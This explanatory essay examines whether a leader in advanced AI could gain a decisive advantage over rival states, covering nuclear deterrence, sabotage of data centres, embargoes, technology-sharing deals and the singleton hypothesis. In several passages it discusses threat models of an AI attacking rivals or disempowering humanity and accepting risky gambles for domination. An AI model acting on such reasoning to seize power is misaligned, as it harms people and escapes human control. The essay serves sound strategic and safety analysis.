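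### What the model assumes

The simple model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can. It also assumes that there are only two actors, who both know which one is ahead, decide only once and cannot bargain.

The nuclear monopoly shows how much depends on the first of these. If Norstad's minimum of 123 bombs was enough for an attack, the United States needed a little under four years from its first test to build enough. The Soviet lag was a little over four years, and the Soviet Union needed several more to build a force that could strike back. Attack time was clearly shorter than lag plus defence time, so the model predicts an American victory, but the United States did not attack. If the Harmon committee was right, using 123 bombs would not have counted as an attack in the model anyway, because the Soviet Union would have survived.

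Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go on to let the leader choose. Call the value it places on a successful attack *W*, on a failed one *F* and on leaving its rival alone *N*. If its chance of success is *p*, attacking is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F*, and it attacks if that is more than *N*. Rearranged, it attacks if

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

If failure carries no penalty, so that *F* equals *N*, any chance of success is enough to justify an attack. They conclude that an AI in the lead would almost always attack unless the penalty for failure were heavy.

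Uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive. An actor that may be behind is less likely to succeed and has more reason to put its effort into defence. The Central Intelligence Agency's mistake in 1949 suggests that such uncertainty is realistic, though in that case the leader overestimated its lead, which would have encouraged an attacker to wait.

Having more rivals also helps a multipolar order survive, since the leader has to beat all of them. If the leader had a 90% chance against each of five rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of beating all five would be 59%.

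Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the follower could protect itself by bargaining, because a leader that accepted concessions would still gain by attacking later, and the concessions would have made it stronger. They acknowledge that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep its word.

They modelled the contest on hacking, where an attack can plausibly disable its target outright. They think a campaign to disempower humanity would look more like an ordinary war, which the model does not describe well. For the same reason, it would not describe a campaign against a large country well. The best Chinese AI models are three to eight months behind the American ones. An attack carried out entirely by computer might be finished in that time, but one that needed new factories and a new generation of weapons would probably take longer.

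### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Any leader in AI today would face rivals that already have nuclear weapons. In the model's terms, the rivals' defence is complete before the race begins, so the length of the lag would not matter as long as that defence still worked. Strictly speaking, nuclear weapons deter an attack by threatening severe retaliation rather than block it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks superintelligence would stop nuclear deterrence from working. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his claim, from the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of only months could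 be enough if AI progress became very rapid.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that to escape deterrence, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived.

A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. This would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. If a country has 600 warheads, roughly China's number in 2025, and a strike destroys each with 99% probability, six would survive on average. If the results were independent, the chance that none survived would be about one in 400. For a 90% chance of destroying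 them all, the strike would have to destroy each warhead with 99.98% probability.

Real failures would be correlated, because one submarine carries many warheads and a method of finding submarines might find all of them or none. This could make a perfect strike more likely than these figures imply, but it would also make the attacker's estimate of its chances less reliable.

The defender can cheaply make its weapons harder to target by using decoys or by moving the weapons at random, so that no intelligence can predict where they will be. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

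He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course in flight, and bombs do not have to arrive by missile. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and might bring in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. Even thousands of interceptors for every missile would not stop any of these.

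Hacking might get around these obstacles. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems. Fearon replies that such damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the enemy's weapons or overthrow its government before the systems recovered. He expects countries to isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks more strictly as the threat grows.

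Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the danger to deterrence more seriously. AI might find warheads and submarines by analysing intelligence, and fast autonomous weapons might knock out command centres before anyone could respond. Swarms of small drones might do great damage without clearly justifying a nuclear response. Yet they too doubt that the first country to build human-level AI could dominate the others.

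One of their reasons is that there may be no single decisive step in AI. If AI advances through numbered levels of capability, a country at level 30 might be able to defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They add that rivals could sabotage the leader's work, or steal its models, since no laboratory can yet keep out a determined state. They also point out that military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, and that robotics, which might build them, has advanced more slowly than software.

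Another of their reasons applies even if one developer pulls far ahead. A country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its own AI. An intelligence explosion would produce the largest leads but leave the least time to make sure that the AI obeys, so human control would be most doubtful when the lead was largest.

The dispute between Fearon and Aschenbrenner depends largely on how much time followers would have to respond. Fearon's countermeasures would work only if they were in place before the new weapons, and navies take years to build submarines. He admits that speed could matter. A follower a few months behind would have its own AI to help it adapt and would probably see the leader building interceptor factories, but a follower surprised by much more advanced AI would have neither advantage.

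It is also hard to say what such an AI could do. Fearon complains that if we can imagine it having any ability the laws of physics allow, there is no defence against anything and no policy worth discussing. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning about Fearon's confidence, but it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's confidence any better.

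The defender has one lasting advantage. Because the attacker has to be almost certain of success, the defender only has to make it plausible that a few bombs will get through. Fearon's argument is stronger for a lead like those of the past few years.

### What deterrence leaves unprotected

Fearon's example of a protected country is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. If he is right, even a leader a hundred times as rich as its rivals, as in many of Sytsma's simulations, could not conquer those with secure nuclear forces. The order would remain multipolar in the sense that no power controlled all the others.

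But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Fearon does not claim that deterrence protects the rest. Deterrence also protects a nuclear state's vital interests better than its minor ones. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. A state with a technological lead could exploit this by advancing in small steps. Hardly any government would risk its cities to stop a rival from building factories in a desert or in orbit, even if enough of them would eventually leave it helpless.

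Fear of that outcome could cause a war. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that governments would start such a war over a technology that many still regard as science fiction, but think it would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

### Who would use a decisive advantage

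In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a human group able to take over the world might hold back because people are averse to risk, follow moral rules, are often unsure of their own strength and find it hard to act together. An AI might have none of these restraints.

In the formula for when a leader attacks, the chance of success it needs depends heavily on its risk aversion. Suppose a country has a quarter of the world's resources and that a failed attack would destroy it, so that *F* is zero. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, the whole world is worth four times what it has now, and it attacks if its chance of success is above 25%. Most people do not value things that way. If the country values owning everything at only 1.2 times what it has now, it needs a chance above 83%. One reader of Katja Grace's summary used this point to explain American restraint in the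 1940s. The reader argued that a government would refuse a gamble with equal chances of world domination and destruction, while an AI seeking the resources of the whole universe might accept it.

An AI need not be like that. Its developers might train it to be cautious or to obey rules, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building systems for which the value of more resources has an upper limit. People are not reliably restrained either. Hitler took enormous risks for conquest, and a single leader without moral inhibitions might do so again.

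AI could also let leaders start a war with less cooperation from other people. An American president who wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1948 would have needed bomber crews, bomb assembly teams, allies willing to lend their airfields and a public willing to fight the war that followed. Any of them might have refused. Davidson and two co-authors, in a paper that Fearon cites, warn that the head of an AI project or of a government might acquire an AI workforce loyal to one person, with control over armies of robots and drones. Such a leader could attack with the agreement of very few people.

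## What the followers can do together

Nuclear weapons protect at most nine states, and are most effective against the most serious threats. Followers without them need another way to stop a leader from widening its lead. They can pool their economies, withhold things the leader needs, threaten its projects or bargain with it.

### Pooling their economies

Davidson's Forethought essay implies that followers who trade freely with one another can outgrow the leader if together they start with more than half of world output. But a bare majority pulls ahead only after enormous growth. The table applies Davidson's hyperbolic equation to two blocs that neither trade with nor copy each other.

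| Larger bloc's share of world output at the start | Its share once it has grown 10-fold | Its share once it has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 84% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% |
| 75% | 95% | 99.5% |

In the model, followers with 49% would lose little ground for most of the time before output becomes infinite, and then lose it very quickly. Output takes 90% of that time to grow tenfold and 99% to grow a hundredfold.

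The calculation also assumes that every country gets the technology at once. Davidson points out that a leader that got it first might pass half of world output by itself. American output would have to triple relative to everyone else's to go from a quarter of the world total to half. If it doubled every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, that would take about twenty months. A bloc of all the other countries would have to start growing as fast before then to keep its majority.

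Losing foreign trade might not deter such a leader. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade could temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, because no country makes everything it needs. An economy growing by 3% a year would need 37 years to recover, but one that doubled every year would need only 19 months. The leader could also withdraw gradually, so that its output never fell, or use the threat of withdrawal to get trade terms that preserved its lead.

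Pooling research is harder than trading. In Kokotajlo's toy model, nine followers who shared all their secrets would overtake the leader, but he doubted that such a coalition would form. Each member would benefit from the others' secrets even if it withheld its own best ones. A trading bloc needs less trust, since a firm can sell a machine without revealing how to make it. But the bloc's members would have to resist the leader's offers. If German factories could earn more by using American AI, their owners would object to a bloc that forbade it.

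### The precedent problem

Davidson also considers what might happen after a majority won. Imagine a hundred people with equal shares of the world's output. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until only two were left, neither with a majority. Someone joining the first 51 without knowing who would later break away would have about a one in 25 chance of being in the final pair.

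People who foresaw this might refuse to start, but foresight would not protect everyone. Suppose nobody will join a group that might later exclude them. Two people are safe together, since neither has a majority. Three are not, because two of them could exclude the third. Four are safe, because any three who excluded the fourth would then be an unsafe group of three. By the same reasoning, the larger safe groups have 8, 16, 32 or 64 members. Sixty-four of the original hundred could therefore exclude the other 36 without fearing later exclusion themselves.

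Davidson gives four other reasons a bloc might go ahead. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that no smaller group within the bloc could use to justify a second split. AI might help them make binding promises to stay together. Or the bloc might be a single country whose government could stop any part from breaking away. He finds the ideology and single-country reasons the most convincing.

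The members of real blocs are also unequal. By Davidson's figures, the United States and its closest allies produce just over half of the world's output, and the United States produces about half of the bloc's share. Once such a bloc had outgrown the rest of the world, the United States would need only one small partner to outgrow the remaining allies. Those allies have good reason to demand guarantees before they help exclude anyone.

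### Withholding what the leader needs

A few companies supply things that no AI developer can yet do without. The most important are ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how quickly a leader with superintelligent AI could replace ASML.

An embargo preserves a multipolar order if the followers can catch up before the leader finds a substitute. Followers who are six months behind have enough time if the substitute takes two years to develop, but not if the leader's AI can develop one in four months. The leader would also keep the chips it already had, so an embargo would only stop its computing power from growing. In Sytsma's model, scarce hardware can turn a growing lead into a shrinking one, though even the strongest denial policy rarely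 worked once AI research reinforced itself.

So far, the leader's side has used these chokepoints more than the followers have. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, and Taiwan depends on American protection. If the United States tried to leave its own partners behind, they could threaten to withhold the same supplies, but China could not count on their help.

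A chokepoint can also become a target. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because so many of the world's advanced chips are made there.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that great powers will sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate them, and that if every power expects this, none will try. The paper is by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. It calls this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes the relationship between the great powers.

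A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It might then blackmail employees into tampering with the training data, or hack the computers to make training quietly go wrong, as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a leader could protect itself by moving its computers underground. Construction could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

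This kind of deterrence works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest an understanding not to fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing which projects count as threatening, and allowing inspections. An AI inspector might report whether a site was building a forbidden model and reveal nothing else it had seen. They want the standoff to give states time to set up such arrangements, not to last for decades.

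Critics doubt that a follower would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a government can see nuclear missiles coming and usually knows who launched them, but AI progress involves no such unmistakable event. A leader that advances in small steps may never do anything that clearly justifies an attack, and its rivals may misjudge how capable its models are.

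In a reply below the article, a defender of the proposal suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. The defender expected such research to take months to produce a superintelligence, which would give rivals time to detect and disrupt the work. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a foreign spy could easily miss when people stopped contributing.

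A simple calculation shows why this uncertainty matters. Let *p* be the chance that the leader's project would let it dominate the follower, *q* the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and *e* the chance that sabotage would start a nuclear war. If the follower considers domination and nuclear war equally bad, sabotage is worthwhile if

*p* · *q* > *e*

Suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of success. If the follower thinks there is a 10% chance of domination, it should act only if the risk of nuclear war is below 5%. At a 90% chance of domination, it should accept a risk of up to 45%. Strong evidence of danger will probably come late, when the leader's AI may be able to block the sabotage.

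The risk of escalation also weakens the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit that many if the leader trained its best model at a single site, but a leader that expected an attack could spread the training across many sites.

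*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that both sides need to be able to observe and sabotage each other's projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better AI might improve surveillance and computer security enough to defeat both covert sabotage and hacking. A follower could then threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

Even if sabotage worked, it would protect only the states able to carry it out. The United States and China might stay independent of each other this way while smaller countries remained dependent on one of them.

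Mazarr, who works at RAND, objects that the proposal misreads the Cold War. In his view, peace lasted because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, not because both were always ready to try. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and disperse and protect their data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making the AI industry more resilient.

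Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to be vulnerable so that rivals can stop a bid for dominance, while Mazarr wants them to be secure so that nobody is tempted to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single project would threaten to dominate everyone. If he is wrong and a lead can become decisive within months, securing data centres would also make it harder for rivals to stop a bid for dominance.

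### Whether a race would cause a war

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions usually used to justify an American race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China's government would have reason to attack before the Americans finished.

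The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not realise what was at stake, but that contradicts the case for racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but one that large would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they thought they could win, but then the race would be close and the United States might lose.

States have attacked unfinished weapons programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb rather than attacking. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless research, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

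Whether the two countries could agree not to race depends on what they think the winner would gain. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone and would race only if it feared the other would. They think this because the winner would risk a war, the loss of control over its AI and, if the United States won, the end of American democracy.

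*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal development and a faster, riskier version. Both tend to speed up if they think the advantage of being first outweighs the dangers. If they think the dangers are greater, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. The outcome depends on the danger that governments perceive, so research showing that a race is dangerous helps only if both governments believe it.

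### Trading technology for restraint

Followers may also be able to get something in return for limiting their research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states doing research that could eventually produce a transformative AI. Each discovery is useful in itself and has a fixed chance of being the last one needed. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. The state that finishes first gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

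Under the proposed deal, the follower stops its own research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both start racing.

In one example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each round, and each discovery has a 10% chance of completing the technology, so a leader working alone would need 25 rounds on average. A deal to share works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower that is one behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, and if it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share because it has little to fear.

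Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it occurs when each small discovery is fairly valuable. If small discoveries are worth less, a follower that is far enough behind gives up the race anyway. If they are worth too much, no gap makes a deal possible. A higher cost of losing can also help make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's cost from 4 units per round to 1, the leader has less reason to fear a race and refuses to share at any gap.

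A leader that wants a follower to stop racing may have to share technology, because paying the follower to stop doesn't always work. The leader would pull further ahead while it paid, and might stop paying once the follower was too far behind to threaten it. A follower that foresaw this would reject the money. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. Some deals hold even if the leader can't detect secret research, particularly if the finished technology is far off or accidents would do great harm.

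Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but states without them wanted something in return. The superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. About forty states could build nuclear weapons, yet only nine have them. The treaty is one reason, and another is that many of the others rely on an ally's weapons. However, some studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb.

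An agreement like this can prevent a race without preserving a multipolar order. In the model, the follower lets the leader finish first, and the leader keeps its last discovery to itself. If the finished technology gives a decisive advantage, the follower has given up its independence for a share of the earlier discoveries. To remain a power, it would also need access to the finished technology or some control over how the leader used it.

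### Whether a leader can promise restraint

A leader might try to reassure the others that it would not use a decisive advantage against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. One difficulty is that its rivals could punish a broken promise today but might be unable to do so once it had a decisive advantage. Another is that a different government, or the same one after becoming dominant, might want different things.

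A large sacrifice made in advance would prove little, because a state that planned to conquer its rivals would gladly make it to avoid being attacked in the meantime. A penalty for breaking the promise is more convincing, but only if it is larger than what the state could gain by dominating others. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They would have to be valuable enough for their loss to matter, and the United States might capture them before the host could act.

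The United States could also make it harder for itself to attack other countries. It might build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, which Drexler proposed in 1987 as "active shields". It might train its AI models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that the United States had no secret model without these limits.

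Patell and Guest think partial reassurance could still prevent a war, because rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would use one. In the formula for sabotage, halving *p* also halves the risk of nuclear war that a follower would accept in order to attack. Reassurance alone would not keep the order multipolar, because followers that relied only on the leader's goodwill would still be in its power. Having chips they could seize would give them some power of their own.

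Agreed limits on AI could stop a leader from gaining such an advantage. Laboratories might agree to stop at a certain level of capability until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. A follower six months behind could catch up while the leader waited six months at the limit.

Such an agreement would need a measure of capability that is hard to game. A leader could evade a limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, can make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its perplexity. Even with a better measure, limits that bound only American companies would help Chinese laboratories catch up, which gives Washington a reason to oppose any agreement that leaves China out.

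## How long a multipolar order could last

A multipolar order that survives one powerful technology can still end when the next one arrives. Even if secure nuclear forces, embargoes and agreements kept several powers independent while AI matured, a later technology could give one of them a new lead, and the others would have to protect themselves again.

### How a small risk adds up

If each major technological transition has a 10% chance of turning a multipolar order into a singleton, the chance that the order survives four transitions is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

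| Risk at each transition | Ended after 4 | Ended after 10 | Ended after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 34% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 59% | 89% | 99% |

*Space settlement and the time of perils* discusses a similar point that the philosopher David Thorstad has made about human extinction. A steady risk of extinction makes a long future unlikely unless humanity is passing through a dangerous period after which the risk falls.

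In the table, the risk never falls. If it instead started at 10% and halved at each transition, the chance that the order would ever end would be only about 19%. But if the risk fell more slowly, from 1/10 to 1/11, then to 1/12 and so on, the chance of surviving *n* transitions would be 9/(9 + *n*), which is 69% after four transitions but approaches zero as *n* grows.

The table also assumes that surviving one transition does not change the odds for the next. Suppose instead that the risk is either always zero, because defence is strong enough, or always 20%, and that we think the two equally likely. The average risk is still 10%, but the chance that the order ends within twenty transitions is 49% instead of 88%. If it survived the first four, we could be 71% confident that the risk was zero.

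History is little help in choosing between these assumptions. The world stayed multipolar through the spread of farming, industry and nuclear weapons, but an order with a 20% risk of ending at each transition would still have about an even chance of surviving all three.

A singleton might also break up. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government could last a million years and still rule for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will support life. If, at each transition, a singleton had a 1% chance of breaking up and a multipolar order had a 10% chance of ending, the world would be multipolar about one-eleventh of the time in the long run.

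### When the technology stops improving

A technological lead may also end without anyone defeating the leader. In the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson points out that a leader will eventually reach the limits of what technology can do. The leader then stops growing, while the others catch up by copying its discoveries.

If the leader produces 90% of the world's output when it reaches the limit, the rest of the world has to increase its output ninefold to match it. That would take about 23 years at 10% growth a year, or just over three years if output doubled annually.

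This assumes that the followers can obtain as much energy, land and raw material as the leader, since equal technology does not make up for having fewer resources. It also assumes that they remain free to catch up. A leader with nine times the output of everyone else combined could use even three years to secure a lasting advantage by buying their factories or stopping their research.

Some followers might also stop growing long before they reach the limits of technology. Assadi mentions the "middle-income trap", in which a developing economy stalls before it becomes rich. If one group of countries stagnated for a century while another grew at 3% a year, the second group's economy would grow 19-fold relative to the first's. The second group might then be able to conquer the first without any acceleration in growth.

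### Seizing resources in space

Davidson thinks resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than any country confined to the planet. If a leader with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep that share even after other countries matched its technology.

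In that example, the leader takes space resources in proportion to its output, which preserves its advantage without increasing it. Davidson leaves open whether the strongest country could take more than its proportional share. Other countries might foresee the danger and resist, or the leader might persuade them that it would respect their sovereignty.

A formula that economists use for contests shows what is at stake. If the leader has a share *s* of the world's output, suppose its share of the new resources is

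*s*^*a* / (*s*^*a* + (1 − *s*)^*a*)

The exponent *a* measures how much the contest favours the stronger side. With 60% of output, the leader gets 60% of the resources if *a* is 1, 69% if *a* is 2 and 88% if *a* is 5. It gets more than 90% only if *a* is above about 5.4, so a modest majority of output leads to near-total control only if the contest very strongly favours the stronger side.

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, thinks it might be. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone describes contests for control of Earth, then the Sun's energy, then the galaxy. The winner of the second would build a Dyson swarm, a huge array of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and use its power to mine asteroids for material to make more collectors. Even a thousandth of a complete swarm would receive over a million times as much sunlight as Earth does.

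Growth of this kind gives an early starter a large advantage. In Stone's example, the first actor's collectors cover 80 times their original area after four years. If it spent $500 million at the start, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match it. The first actor might also shade a rival's collectors by building closer to the Sun. It might hide its plans for a while by pretending that the collectors were only for powering a mine, though Stone gives this about a 20% chance of working.

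A powerful rival government could afford $40 billion, but manufacturing and launching that much equipment might take too long. One reader objected that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that every power with the technology would start at once and let no rival gain a year's lead. Another reader doubted that anyone could hide a research effort larger than the Apollo programme.

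Davidson, commenting on the essay, suspected that Earth had enough room for growth to produce a decisive advantage before anyone went to space. Stone estimates that the contest on Earth will settle about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%. The contest for the galaxy accounts for almost nothing in this estimate, because anyone who controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving the solar system. These are personal guesses. Stone's estimate that a complete swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build rests partly on an unpublished model.

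The first country in space might try to keep others out. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers whether it could fill Earth's orbit with enough debris to make later launches prohibitively difficult. *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* concludes that debris is unlikely to trap civilisation on Earth for long. It is somewhat more likely that a country that had already left Earth would use debris to make it more expensive for others to catch up.

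Nuclear deterrence may do little to protect a state's claims in space. Stone doubts that a superpower could convincingly threaten to cause its own destruction unless it received half of the galaxy. Nuclear weapons are also poor at protecting minor interests, such as distant asteroids.

### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

In his 2006 note, Bostrom proposes the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks it "more likely true than not".

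One of his reasons is that political units have grown larger. Bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation-states, and countries now belong to regional alliances and international organisations. If this continued, it would end in a single order for the whole world. Assadi extends the pattern back to biology, where single cells came before complex bodies, which came before ant colonies and wolf packs.

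But Assadi also points out that no organism has ever included all life. Separate units have kept competing throughout their growth. Some large political units have also split in recent history. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

Bostrom's next reason is that technology could make it easier to govern a very large population and prevent revolts. His examples are better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI. He says encryption could have the opposite effect, because people who can hide what they do are harder to control from the centre. In 2026, AI found weaknesses in some encryption, which suggests that this protection could fail.

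He also expects people to want a singleton if problems such as arms races become more pressing and separate powers can't solve them. Yet people may resist if they think the drawbacks and risks of creating one outweigh the benefits. Separate actors can solve some shared problems without a ruler. Assadi's example is the Turkish fishing community of Alanya, which in the 1970s divided its waters into numbered spots. Licensed fishers drew lots for their first spot and then moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places and could easily see who was cheating.

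Bostrom's hypothesis has no deadline. A multipolar order could last ten thousand years and the hypothesis could still be true, so someone can accept it and also think that the first developer of advanced AI will fail to take control.

### Conquest through uneven growth

Assadi considers how one country might get far enough ahead to conquer the world. By Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration might take a country that starts with 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95%.

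The British example does not support a share as high as 95%. Growing from 1% to 15% of world output multiplies the ratio between a country's output and everyone else's by about 17. Another 17-fold increase in that ratio would raise the country's share from 15% to about 76%, but reaching 95% would take more than a hundredfold increase. A share of 76% might still be enough for conquest, but other countries' growth could accelerate soon afterwards, as it did after Britain's.

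Assadi also warns against considering only the powers that exist today. In the year 600, someone wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires, and would have missed the rise of Islam. A new religion or ideology might succeed where today's states would fail, and might win over much of the world without conquering it.

### Unification after the first transition

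In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses how several powers might survive the development of superintelligence and still end up under one authority after a second breakthrough. For example, the first superintelligent workers might be computer copies of human minds, which later invent an AI that improves itself. If research by then runs thousands of times faster than before, one power might finish the new technology in hours while its rival is still a few days behind.

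This advantage would disappear if copying sped up as much as invention, which Davidson expects. Bostrom's argument depends on how abrupt the second breakthrough is compared with everything else happening at the time. If all research is very fast, fewer breakthroughs may be abrupt by that standard.

The leader might also be more willing to attack. A population of digital minds could keep backups, so a retaliatory strike that destroyed nine-tenths of it would be much less of a deterrent. The leader might also be able to govern more territory. Organisations usually become harder to manage as they grow, but a state staffed by a billion copies of one loyal digital worker would avoid part of that problem.

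The powers might instead unite by treaty, to avoid wars and divide space peacefully. They would need a way to detect cheating, and perhaps to punish it. An agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any signatory would itself be a singleton.

Promises alone may not be enough to prevent war. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving the first country 60% of whatever they are disputing, but it might later demand the rest despite promising not to.

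One remedy is for each side to deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement. Another is for the rivals to build robots together that would enforce the agreement automatically, provided neither side could tamper with them. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it is to rule out tampering. Contestants had to write inspection software for nuclear disarmament that looked legitimate but secretly accepted fake warheads. The winner's program accepted an object containing only a tiny amount of nuclear material as a warhead.

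Negotiators could also fail to agree on how to share the gains. Bostrom imagines a digital power that verifiably commits to rejecting any deal that gives it less than 99%. If its participation is essential, the others must accept 1% or get nothing. They could protect themselves by committing first to refuse unfair offers, but two powers that had both committed not to yield might end up at war. Bostrom sees no clear reason why bargaining would long delay an agreement that would eventually be reached, though he accepts that the powers might fight indefinitely and never unite.

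Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives power-sharing agreements as an example of something people should not leave for superintelligence to arrange. Countries have more reason to accept equal shares while each still thinks it might lose.

### Whether strong defence could last

A balance among several powers would be safest if defence were much easier than attack. Assadi suggests that the people of the Andaman Islands once had this kind of security. Farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers from most good land on the continents, but they could not reach remote islands until they had better ships. The islanders did not develop stronger defences to match, so those ships ended their security.

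The distances between stars might provide longer protection. Stone estimates that someone attacking another star system would have to spend about five times as much as the defender, and perhaps twenty times. A defender could spread clouds of debris to absorb the first shots and give warning. It could also repair damage using nearby material, while an attacker 100 light years away would have to wait a century to see whether its weapons had worked.

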